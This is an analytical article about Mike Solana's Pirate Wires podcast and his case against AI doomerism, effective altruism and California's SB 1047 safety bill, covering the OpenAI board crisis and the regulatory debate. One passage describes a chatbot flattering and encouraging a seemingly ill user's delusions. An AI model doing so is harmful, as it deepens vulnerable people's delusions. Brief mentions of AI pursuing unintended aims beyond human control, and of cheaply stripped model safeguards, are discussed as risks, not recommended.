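# Mike Solana's Pirate Wires podcast and its case against AI doomerism and AI safety regulation

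## The podcast, its makers and how much of it is about AI

Pirate Wires is an American media company that publishes a newsletter, a website and a podcast on technology, politics and culture. Mike Solana, its founder and editor-in-chief, is also chief marketing officer of Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. On the podcast, Solana discusses the week's news with staff writers and guests. He believes in technology and scorns the fear of an AI catastrophe, the people who spread it and the laws they favour.

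Solana has made his case against AI doomerism and AI safety regulation on the podcast, in the newsletter and as a guest on other people's shows. He made much of his fullest argument outside the podcast, so the source of each statement matters.

### Solana and his company

Solana graduated from Boston University in 2007 with a degree in English. He had been interested in libertarianism since high school, moved left for a while as a student, and then moved back. In 2014 he published a novel, *Citizen Sim*, and wrote an article for Wired titled "Stop Writing Dystopian Sci-Fi—It's Making Us All Fear Technology". The article appeared eight years before ChatGPT, so the complaint behind his later remarks about AI, that frightening stories teach people to fear machines, dates from before AI became a political subject. He also founded and hosts Hereticon, a conference for ideas outside the mainstream.

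Pirate Wires grew out of an earlier podcast, Problematic, which Solana started in March 2020. The newsletter followed soon after. He chose the name Pirate Wires because it reminded him of internet piracy and pirate radio, among other things. Founders Fund and Thiel funded the newsletter in its early days. It later hired several editors and became a full media company with more than 100,000 subscribers. Paid subscriptions cost $20 a month or $120 a year. The Pirate Wires podcast started in 2023.

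Solana maintains that Pirate Wires is fully independent, but he has kept his post at Founders Fund. When the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale had him on his own podcast, Lonsdale introduced him as both chief marketing officer of Founders Fund and founder of Pirate Wires. When Solana dismisses a proposed rule for AI companies, he is also a senior employee of a firm that makes its money from technology companies. This is a reason to check his claims about regulation against other people's, though it doesn't make him wrong, and the Wired headline suggests that he would hold much the same view without the job.

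### Doomers, decels and their opponents

Solana freely uses the slang of the AI debate. An "AI doomer", a mostly derogatory term, is someone who thinks that advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity. People with this view worry, roughly, that a system much more capable than its makers could pursue aims they never intended, and that by then they could not stop it. They speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future. AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by acting against human intentions.

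"Decel", short for "decelerationist", is an insult for people who want AI development slowed. A decel need not be a doomer, since someone may want slower development to protect jobs or artists without expecting a catastrophe. Solana opened *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, a newsletter of November 2023, with the line "it is not enough to be non-decel, we must be anti-decel". The newsletter covered the few days in which the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost the fight over his return. The line, which reworks a well-known slogan about racism, is typical of Solana in that it can be hard to tell how much he is joking.

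The opposing views are accelerationism and techno-optimism. Accelerationism, often written e/acc, is the view that people should develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. Techno-optimism is the broader belief that new technology is the main source of human progress, and that mostly fear and rules hold it back. The investor Marc Andreessen popularized the term "techno-optimism" with a manifesto in October 2023. Andreessen and Horowitz (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, presented technology as "a liberating force" that can bring growth and abundance for everyone. A techno-optimist could in principle accept safety tests for the largest AI models if the tests were cheap and the danger real, but this is harder for an accelerationist because any test takes time.

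Effective altruism (EA) and the Rationalists are frequent targets on the podcast. EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It began with questions such as which charities save the most lives per dollar, and has since become a large funder of work on AI risk. The Rationalists are an online community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, and much of the early argument about AI risk took place there. Some people belong to both groups, but an effective altruist may work on malaria and have no view about AI, and a Rationalist may give nothing to charity.

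### The show

A typical episode lasts between an hour and an hour and forty minutes and covers three to six stories. Solana and his colleagues usually record on Thursday and publish on Friday, so news can break before an episode comes out. The verdict in Donald Trump's criminal trial, for example, came a few hours after they finished recording episode 55 in May 2024, according to a note on the episode. The schedule also means that their comments on a new AI product are often first reactions, made within a few days of its release.

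Brandon Gorrell, a Pirate Wires editor, appears with Solana in most episodes. Sanjana Friedman, a staff writer, was the other regular in the spring of 2024. Riley Nork first appeared in episode 53, that May, and soon became a regular, and Blake Dodge joined as a new writer a year later. Matt Marlinski, the producer, sometimes speaks on the show. The staff often discuss their own articles, so the podcast is partly a companion to the newsletter. They spent the first twenty minutes of episode 58, *Trump Coin Chaos, Fake Right Wing Vibe Shift In Tech?, Ukraine Update*, on the uproar over their own report that Trump had an official cryptocurrency on the way.

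Guests come mostly from the right-leaning or contrarian end of technology and media, such as the former drug-company executive Martin Shkreli and the comedian Bridget Phetasy. Exceptions include Kelsey Piper and Liv Boeree, who both take AI risk seriously and appeared within two weeks of each other in 2025. Pirate Wires has also released interviews outside its numbered episodes, including one with Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, and one with Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, both in September 2024.

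From August 2024 until at least mid-November, the show ran a talent contest called Pirate Idol. Contestants debated a set topic to win a place as a regular contributor, and listeners voted in the comments. The contest took up well over half an hour of some episodes. Polymarket, a betting market, sponsored segments on the election odds that autumn. In 2025 the sponsor was AdQuick, an advertising company, which gave the show a billboard in Times Square reading "Moon Should Be A State", the slogan on Pirate Wires merchandise.

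Episode 50 came out on 26 April 2024. Solana announced a break in episode 92, on 28 March 2025. Pirate Wires told listeners that it was "retooling and reimagining the show" and would return in a few weeks. The show came back eight weeks later, on 23 May, little changed apart from the new writer. The first episode back covered air travel, dating apps and the Democrats' search for a Joe Rogan of their own. Episode 97 followed on 20 June 2025. Podcast listings include an April 2026 episode with the election forecaster Nate Silver.

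It is unconfirmed whether Turpentine, Erik Torenberg's network of technology podcasts, ever distributed the show. In *Introducing Turpentine*, Torenberg offered to handle all the logistics for busy hosts, but he did not name Pirate Wires among the first shows. His later business summary counts 21 shows without listing them. The only clear link is that Turpentine's *Upstream*, which Torenberg hosts, re-released an interview he had recorded with Solana in 2020. The podcast's own feed lists Pirate Wires as the publisher.

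### How often AI comes up

Pirate Wires publishes show notes for each episode, with a paragraph on the contents and usually a list of segments and their start times. By a rough count, the notes list AI as a topic in six of 27 episodes from April 2024 to June 2025 (numbers 50 to 58, 66 to 74 and 91 to 97, plus the Luckey and Tan interviews).

| Episode | Date | AI topic | Time given to it |
|---|---|---|---|
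| 53 | 17 May 2024 | GPT-4o and "AI girlfriends" | 24 of 71 minutes |
| 54 | 24 May 2024 | Scarlett Johansson's voice | 15 of 67 minutes |
| Garry Tan interview | 18 September 2024 | AI, among other subjects | Not broken down; 41 minutes in all |
| 92 | 28 March 2025 | Images in the style of Studio Ghibli | About 20 of 83 minutes |
| 93 | 23 May 2025 | Sam Altman's venture with Jony Ive | 17 of 83 minutes |
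| 94 | 30 May 2025 | AI in democracy and government | 7 of 86 minutes |

In the numbered episodes this comes to a little under an hour and a half of AI out of about 33 hours, or about 4%. The count leaves out two episodes from early 2025 that also had AI segments. Episode 85 discussed DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose cheap and capable model had alarmed American investors, and episode 90 discussed ChatGPT's attempts at creative writing. Including them would raise the share somewhat, but it would still be small.

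The hosts mostly discussed taste, manners and celebrity in these stories. GPT-4o was an OpenAI model that could hold a spoken conversation in a warm, human-sounding voice. Pirate Wires announced its segment on the model with "We're All Getting Girlfriends!" and a reference to *Her*, the 2013 film in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, voiced by Scarlett Johansson. A week later the hosts discussed Johansson's threat of legal action against OpenAI over a voice she thought too close to her own, and the episode's question was whether it really sounded like her.

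The Ghibli segment came after ChatGPT users had filled the social network X with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio. Pirate Wires asked whether this was a rare shared moment on social media or "just more internet slop", a dismissive term for mass-produced content. The segment on Altman and Ive, the designer of the iPhone, was billed as being about the aesthetic of the future. None of this is hostile to AI, though some of it mildly criticises AI's products, apparently for being tacky rather than dangerous.

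Episode 94 came closest to the politics of AI. In it, Solana talked to Piper, a journalist, and Patri Friedman, who promotes new self-governing cities, about why the American government builds so little. After an hour, they discussed AI and democracy for seven minutes.

If driverless cars count as AI, the longest AI segment is in episode 96 (13 June 2025) and lasts about 35 minutes. Protesters in Los Angeles had set fire to several Waymos, the driverless taxis of Google's parent company. Pirate Wires called the cars "a victim in this destructive society" and asked whether someone should arm them. The joke fits Solana's general outlook because it treats the people who attack machines as the threat.

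None of the 27 sets of notes lists AI doom, effective altruism or AI safety law as a topic. The gap is most noticeable in September 2024, when California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. The notes for the five numbered episodes from 6 September to 4 October cover the presidential debate, migrants in Ohio and the indictment of New York's mayor, among other topics, but don't mention the bill. However, for three of the five, Pirate Wires published a summary paragraph rather than a proper list of segments, and the bill may well have come up in the interview with Tan.

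Most of the podcast's time goes instead to American party politics, followed by the press, the city of San Francisco and left-wing protest. Activists who warn of a different catastrophe get more time than AI doomers do. Episode 58 spends 21 minutes on Just Stop Oil, a British climate group whose members had just attacked Stonehenge. The episode notes call the group a "clown show", and Pirate Wires adds that this kind of attack "makes us just want to burn more oil". A joke about oil is weak evidence of a view on AI, but the coverage resembles that of AI doomers in that the summary focuses on the people giving the warning and hardly mentions their evidence.

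The count probably understates how much the show has discussed AI risk, for two reasons. The simpler one is that show notes don't record everything. Solana tends to digress, and a five-minute aside about doomers during a segment on OpenAI wouldn't appear in the notes.

The other is the period. The first 49 episodes ran through the second half of 2023 and the first months of 2024, when OpenAI's board crisis and then the trouble over Google's Gemini image generator made these subjects front-page news. A weekly news show hosted by Solana probably covered both. The surviving part of the notes to one episode from those months, Pirate Wires' *Mark Cuban Falls Prey to DEI, Elon's Neuralink Is Here* (number 35), is inconclusive. It lists Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, electric stoves, the aesthetics of the future, and a row over a post by Garry Tan that brought in the San Francisco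 police. The 4% figure therefore best describes the show from the spring of 2024 on. The newsletter is a better record of the months when Solana was angriest about doomers.

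## The case against AI doomers and effective altruism

In the spring of 2023, months before the crisis at OpenAI, Solana was discussing AI risk on other people's podcasts. In March he was the guest on *Will A.I. Destroy The World?* (2023), an episode of the investor Anthony Pompliano's interview show, The Pomp Podcast. AI took up about thirteen of the 47 minutes. Three weeks later he appeared on Moment of Zen's *Mike Solana on SF Politics, Tech & Media fights, Tik Tok policy* (2023), where he and the hosts spent ten minutes on the AI safety debate and considered why AI enthusiasts were losing. One heading in the show notes is "AI criticism is coming from within tech".

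Solana's arguments are much more about why people fear AI than about whether it is dangerous. A fear can have a foolish cause and still be justified, so none of his arguments counts against the doomers by itself.

### Frightening stories

Solana's oldest argument, from a 2014 Wired article, is that people look to fiction for inspiration and build society on what they find there. If most stories about the future end in ruin caused by technology, he wrote, people will come to fear tools that could make their lives better, such as AI, longevity therapy, biotechnology and nuclear energy. The argument is most plausible for AI, because in 2014 hardly anyone had used a capable AI system and most people's idea of one probably came from films.

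The novelist David Brin largely agreed. In *Science Fiction and our Dreams of the Future*, Brin (2014) wrote that he had been making the same point for twenty years, though he blamed the gloom on lazy plotting, because it is easier to endanger a hero if civilization is useless from the start. He made an exception for stories such as Orwell's *1984*, which he called a "self-preventing prophecy" because it warned people away from the future it described. This exception complicates Solana's argument, because whether a frightening story about AI does harm or good depends on whether the danger is real, and an argument about fiction can't settle that.

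Solana's evidence that people were afraid was also poor. He had written that the average American was "overwhelmingly afraid of artificial intelligence". L. M. Sacasas, a critic of technology, pointed out in *The Stories We Tell About Technology* (The Frailest Thing, 2014) that Solana's only support was an unscientific survey. About 17% of respondents found intelligent machines frightening, 27% did not, and the other 56% said they feared how humans would use the technology. Sacasas thought this last answer showed some common sense. He also cited a Pew survey in which people optimistic about technology's long-term effects outnumbered pessimists by two to one.

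In *Denying Dystopia*, the science fiction novelist Peter Watts doubted that fiction has much influence. He argued that it mostly gives people reasons to do what they already wanted to do, and pointed out that *1984* had not stopped Britain or America from watching their citizens. If stories do affect behaviour, he added, cheerful ones may well make people complacent.

The argument is also a poor explanation of why people who build AI worry about it. Film audiences may have learned to fear AI from *The Terminator*, but by 2023 those worried included Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had helped to build such systems.

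### A religion for atheists

In his November 2023 newsletter, Solana offered an explanation that could also apply to insiders. He says effective altruists began by looking for important causes that others neglected. Existential risk then displaced their other causes, and they came to rank extinction by AI above every other risk. By that point, he argues, the concern had become a faith for atheists, with an all-powerful, evil machine as its god, the Rationalists' blog posts as its scriptures, and Yudkowsky as its pope.

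These resemblances prove little by themselves, but Solana's comparison includes a serious claim about how beliefs spread. He describes a small, insular group with its own culture, and he thinks any such group is prone to the same irrational psychology. Members depend on each other for esteem, and often for jobs and grants, so anyone who comes to doubt the central belief has a lot to lose by admitting it. Agreement among hundreds of intelligent people may therefore reflect much less independent judgement than an outsider would assume.

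Critics of AI doom often cite past failed prophecies. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* compares the doomers' predictions with a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted ends of the world. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would have survived to add a correct prediction of human extinction, so it would contain only failures whatever the true risk had been. It is still a fair reason to ask doomers for more than confidence in their predictions.

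The obvious reply to Solana is that a motive for holding a belief doesn't show the belief to be false. A reader could accept everything he says about the doomers and still find the premises of their argument about highly capable systems with unintended aims convincing. He doesn't address those premises in the newsletter.

Group pressure is still a good reason to discount testimony. If fifty people hold a view because they trust the same writer, their agreement should count more like one opinion than fifty. So Solana's argument somewhat weakens the appeal to how many brilliant people are worried, but it does almost nothing to rebut a particular argument about how AI systems behave. One way to correct for group pressure is to look for worried people who are outside the group or who have something to lose by saying they are worried.

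Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made a complaint about doomerism close to Solana's. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), Amodei believes that doomerism peaked in 2023 and 2024 and often used exaggerated language. But he made this complaint in an essay warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei had in places made a straw man of people more worried than he was.

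In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, saying that AI might soon design its own successors without human involvement (Quartz, 2026). By August, Amodei was denying responsibility for the public's sense of doom, while noting Anthropic's support for policies that slow frontier AI (Fortune, 2026).

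Amodei is not fully independent. Solana's newsletter notes that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who finances the effective altruist grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is a major investor in Anthropic. A joint slowdown might also suit a company that is already ahead. A July 2026 statement by staff at several AI companies is probably better evidence. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, though they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the agreement was striking given the "bitter rivalries" between the companies. It is no longer plausible, if it ever was, that only a sect with no stake in the industry holds this fear, though none of this shows that the fear is correct.

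### Status, money and the OpenAI board

Solana's religion argument leads to one about incentives. Directors of an ordinary company usually lose money if they wreck it. A non-profit's board controlled OpenAI's business, and by Solana's account none of the directors held equity in it. He argues that people without a financial motive still want something, and that these directors wanted status among effective altruists, who would admire a drastic act against a technology they consider dangerous. He therefore attributes Sam Altman's dismissal to the board answering to its friends instead of to shareholders.

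By Solana's account, the trouble began earlier in 2023, when three of nine directors left and the rest could not agree on replacements. The remaining directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. D'Angelo had created a competing product. Toner and McCauley both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, and McCauley sat on the board of an effective altruist charity. Solana also linked both women to Open Philanthropy, and through it to Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, though he conceded that this link looked tenuous. Toner had published criticism of OpenAI that compared it unfavourably with Anthropic, which Altman regarded as a problem.

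On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Murati tried to bring him back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch, who was worried about AI risk. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, then offered to hire Altman and Brockman. At least 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, and within days the board agreed to bring Altman back.

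Before he could blame ideology for Altman's dismissal, Solana had to rule out that Altman had deserved it. He relied on a statement from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, that the decision was not a response to malfeasance and that there had been "a breakdown in communication". His evidence that the directors wanted status was much weaker, and came mainly from Yudkowsky's posts about the dismissal. In one, Yudkowsky denied having influence over the board, which Solana found suspicious because nobody had asked him.

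Many people in the industry suspected that effective altruism was behind the crisis at OpenAI that week. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quoted Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, as saying that if this was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. But Roberts wrote that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed to the crisis.

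The board vote counts against Solana's version. Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman, but only Toner and McCauley had the ties he documents, and they needed the votes of Sutskever and D'Angelo. Solana recognized this problem in Sutskever's case, and left open whether the others had persuaded him or he shared their beliefs.

Solana also overstated an important piece of evidence. Citing the New York Times, he wrote that Toner had told an OpenAI executive that the destruction of the company would fulfil her mission as a board member. The newspaper had reported her saying only that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. Solana's version makes destruction sound like her goal rather than an outcome that the board's duties might permit. The reported remark was alarming to tell staff, but it is a defensible reading of a charity's obligations. The difference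 matters because the remark is the closest the newsletter comes to direct evidence of a director's motive.

### What came out later

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and concluded that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop (2024).

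However, WilmerHale's findings support much of what Solana said about the directors' conduct. The firm found that the directors acted in a hurry, gave important stakeholders no warning, held no full inquiry, gave Altman no chance to answer and failed to foresee that the company might fall apart. It concluded that they had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. The finding that safety was not the issue needs some caution, because OpenAI published only the summary and, as a company that sells AI, has an obvious interest in saying so.

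On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied (Fortune, 2024). She said that the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also accused him of giving them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and of lying to other directors to get her removed after she published her paper. By her account, safety contributed to his firing as one of the subjects on which the directors felt they could not believe him.

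Her examples vary in strength. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical essay that checks them one by one, accepts the ChatGPT story but doubts its importance. The underlying model had been available to developers for months, and hardly anyone at OpenAI expected the product to succeed. The complaint about safety processes could be serious, but Toner gave no details. The allegation of a lie about her removal rested on her word and anonymous sources, and Altman said he disagreed "very significantly" with her recollection. At that point a reader could reasonably have believed either account.

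The evidence against Altman became stronger in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, an early backer who had left in 2018, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for the directors, RTÉ reported. Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner and McCauley also testified about the decision, according to Click2Houston (2026).

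Altman answered that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Sutskever and Murati have since founded their own AI companies, so they are not disinterested. But they were senior colleagues who testified under oath, and neither fits Solana's picture of an outsider seeking the approval of effective altruists.

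Sutskever's finances also seem to contradict the claim that the directors had no money at stake, and his vote mattered most. He put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News. He left the company in 2024, so he presumably acquired most of this while he worked there, though it would have been worth far less in 2023.

Solana's charge of recklessness has therefore held up much better than his explanation of it. His general point about incentives may also be sound, since directors with large shareholdings would probably have planned the dismissal more carefully or not attempted it. A weaker version of the ideological explanation is also still plausible, because people who think AI could be catastrophic are likely to care more than others when the head of an AI company misleads them about safety. Their beliefs would then be part of the cause, but would also give them a reason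 to act that has nothing to do with status.

### Doubts about his own side

The last part of the newsletter is less partisan than the rest. Solana had wanted Altman to win, and he expected OpenAI to loosen its safety restrictions, which he associated with censorship, once Altman was back in control. But he was uneasy about how uniformly the technology industry had sided with Altman, and he wondered whether his own side was a cult too. People had mourned Altman as if he had died, and some had compared him to Jesus Christ.

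Solana was also troubled that Microsoft had come close to acquiring one of the world's most important companies for almost nothing. He asked how a powerful, centralizing technology would affect censorship and competition if a single corporation with close ties to government controlled it, and why so few of his allies seemed to care. A friend who worked on a rival AI model told him that the choice was apparently between decels and Microsoft, "which is insane". Solana thought Microsoft would probably have been the better master, but he ended by asking why anyone was cheering.

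The programmer Simon Willison (2023) had a similar doubt about OpenAI's staff. In *I'm on the Newsroom Robots podcast, with thoughts on the OpenAI board*, he said 700 employees' readiness to work for Microsoft the next day weakened their image as "plucky independents" keeping AI out of corporate control.

These doubts make the newsletter more honest, but they also weaken the religion argument. If insularity, hero worship and talk of building a god are reasons to distrust the doomers, they are also reasons to distrust the accelerationists. For example, Roberts's article cites a report in The Atlantic that Sutskever led OpenAI employees in chants of "Feel the AGI!", celebrating the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do. According to the report, he also burned a wooden effigy of an AI that did not meet human objectives, which represented the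 fear of AGI.

### Forecasts as noise

By May 2025, Solana was criticizing AI optimists as well as doomers. He did so on TBPN, a daily technology talk show. According to TBPN Digest's *Mike Solana on DC culture shock, the Ezra Klein 'abundance' rebrand* (2025), which summarizes a fragmentary transcript, Solana thinks most predictions about AI are noise because the people who make them have too much to gain from strong claims.

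There is a selection effect behind this. Podcasts invite commentators who say that AI will kill everyone or cure every disease by 2030, and mostly pass over those who say that the next decade is hard to predict. Few people check old forecasts, so being wrong does a commentator little harm. The forecasts that reach the public will therefore be more extreme than what informed people believe on average, even if every forecaster is sincere.

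But if the forecasts are uninformative, the risk remains uncertain, which is little reassurance to someone deciding whether to take precautions. A person who can't tell whether a building is safe doesn't usually conclude that it is. The confident claim that the doomers are wrong is also a forecast, and accelerationists have their own reasons to promote it.

Some dramatic predictions also come true. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. In 2022, predicting this would have sounded like the kind of claim Solana advises people to ignore. The example is a reason not to dismiss a forecast merely because it is dramatic, though one success doesn't show that forecasters are reliable in general.

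In the same interview, Solana said he had seen a chatbot confirm and encourage the delusions of grandeur of a user who seemed to be mentally ill. According to the digest, this was the first time he felt genuinely concerned about AI risk. The digest contrasts such flattery with "misalignment", in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. The contrast is doubtful, because a company that trains a chatbot on people's approval may want it to be helpful and find that it has learned to please. This is a small, non-lethal example of the problem that doomers expect to become much worse in more capable systems. Solana could consistently accept the example and reject the extrapolation, but he would then need an argument for why the problem will stay small.

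### Guests with other views

Solana has had guests on his podcast who could have pressed him on these points, but judging by the show notes, they mostly talked about other things. When Kelsey Piper appeared in episode 94, the seven minutes on AI came under the headings "AI and the Future of Democracy" and "The Role of AI in Governance", which concern what governments might do with AI.

Episode 96 looks like a bigger missed opportunity. The guests were Liv Boeree, a former poker champion, and George Hotz, a programmer and founder of a driver-assistance company, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2023 and thinks the danger is greatly exaggerated. Pirate Wires lists segments on the riots, the burning Waymos and Greta Thunberg's voyage to Gaza, but none on whether AI might get out of control. A week later, in episode 97, Solana spent almost fourteen minutes explaining why he was so optimistic about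 technology, with neither guest present.

Solana's conversation with Nate Silver in April 2026 came closer to the subject. Silver had invited him to talk about Twitter, but after a series of violent attacks on Altman in San Francisco, they began with political violence instead. By Solana's later account, they then discussed the state of AI and the technology industry's response to the public mood. They also predicted how the government would relate to the large AI companies, so Solana evidently doesn't regard every forecast about AI as noise.

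## The case against AI safety regulation and "woke AI"

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked Congress to regulate his own industry (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). He proposed requiring AI developers to get a government licence before releasing their models, according to the notes to The New York Times' *Mr. Altman Goes to Washington + Casey Goes on This American Life*. Ten days later, Solana returned to the podcast Moment of Zen to discuss the hearings.

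The show notes to Moment of Zen's *Mike Solana on Twitter under Elon, Sam Altman's PR strategy, political polarization* (2023) list about 22 minutes on AI. Solana and the hosts began with what he would say to Congress, then compared Altman's approach to regulation with those of Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase. The notes give only headings and times, not Solana's answers, but the three executives had approached regulation differently. Zuckerberg had asked for new internet rules in 2019, after years of scandal at his company. Armstrong was openly fighting the American securities regulator, which he accused of refusing to write clear rules for cryptocurrency. Altman was inviting regulation while Congress was still learning what ChatGPT was.

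The last AI segment is headed "AI doomerism is just marketing for big AI". This common argument has two parts. The first is that a company warning that its product could end the world is also advertising the product's power. The second is that a licence a rich company can easily afford may keep a poorer rival out of the market.

Solana was still annoyed with Altman in February 2024, when he linked in his Pirate Wires newsletter to a story about Altman repeating his call for an international body to oversee AI and added "UGGGGGhhhhhhh please stop". By May 2025, Altman was telling senators he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). The change supports the suspicion that his earlier enthusiasm for regulation was tactical.

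The marketing argument fits later events less well. When California tried to pass a binding safety law in 2024, doomers supported it and OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, according to the supporters' account in Astral Codex Ten, a Rationalist blog. This doesn't refute the argument, because a company could want a licence that excludes its rivals and still oppose a law that exposes it to lawsuits.

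### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, and the legislature passed it in late August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". A model qualified if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. A fine-tuned version of a covered model, meaning one trained further on new data, also qualified if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

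Before training such a model, the developer had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and similar matters. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. It also had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

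The bill set a high threshold for critical harm. Its definition covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

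Developers would be liable, and the Attorney General would bring the lawsuits. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations, in addition to any damages. The main test would be whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a standard courts already use in negligence cases.

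### Pirate Wires against the bill

Solana wrote an essay, "Bugman vs. The Robots", about the row among technologists when the bill passed the state Senate in May. Pirate Wires then published several more articles against the bill. The most informative is Sanjana Friedman's "California's Controversial AI Bill", a guide to the July 2024 draft.

Friedman objected mainly to the bill's vagueness. Developers would have to state under penalty of perjury that their models posed no "unreasonable risk", although experts did not agree on what harm the models could do. She cited Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who founded Google's AI research team, as saying that leading scientists would disagree about how to comply. She also objected that unelected officials would enforce the law and could change its thresholds from 2027, and that it would apply to any developer doing business in California,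 wherever it was based.

No existing model met the threshold at the time. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest, had used about half the required computing power. But Friedman noted that the computing power used for the largest models was growing four- or fivefold a year, so she expected several to meet the threshold within about a year.

The legislature changed much of what she criticized before the final vote.

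| Provision | Draft of July 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Reasonable assurance of safety | Reasonable care |
| Lying to the state | Perjury | Civil liability |
| State bodies | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board, no division |
| Lawsuits by the Attorney General | Possible before any harm | Only once critical harm is imminent or has occurred |
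| Independent audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Two days after Friedman's guide, Brandon Gorrell reported in Pirate Wires on a possible conflict of interest. Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, a research group that had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy. The center's lobbying arm was one of the bill's three sponsors. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a newly launched company with tools for testing AI models. The bill required audits, so Gorrell argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market he was helping to create. Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan did not intend to offer such audits. Gorrell answered that the company could still sell developers the test data an auditor would need.

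Within a week, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said that its business did not depend on the bill and that it had no position on it. The story about Hendrycks's stake was the most effective thing Pirate Wires published about SB 1047, because it found a specific problem and Hendrycks fixed it. After that, the stake was a poor reason to oppose the bill. Solana's job at a venture capital firm raises a similar question about financial conflicts, although he was writing opinions and Hendrycks was helping to write a law.

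The broadest attack came from Dean W. Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued that the bill would slowly kill the most capable open-source AI. Anyone can download and alter an open-source model, and its developer can't take it back. If developers may be liable for what others do with their models, publishing them becomes riskier, and cautious companies will keep their best models private.

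Ball also argued that effective altruists had captured Wiener. He described them as an insular group whose policy advice amounted to putting themselves in charge of AI. As evidence of their influence, he cited about $5 million that Open Philanthropy had given to campaigns for more housebuilding, a cause Wiener had long championed. This shows that Wiener and the effective altruists shared allies, but it is weak evidence about why he believed in the bill. Ball's claim that almost everyone outside the movement opposed the bill also goes too far, since another of its sponsors, Economic Security California Action, belongs to a network that campaigns against corporate power and for a guaranteed income.

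### The answers and the veto

*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (Brookings, 2024) argues that several of these objections misread the bill. Perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have qualified. The draft stated that "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty. The bill also would not have covered start-ups or academics unless they spent very large sums on training.

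Brookings took the open-source objection more seriously. The draft bill did not make clear whether developers had to be able to shut down models they had already released, and the legislature settled this only in the final amendments. Even then, a jury might have found it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions, since people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. This is a good argument for Ball's prediction, but also for the bill, because it shows how little protection the developers' safeguards gave.

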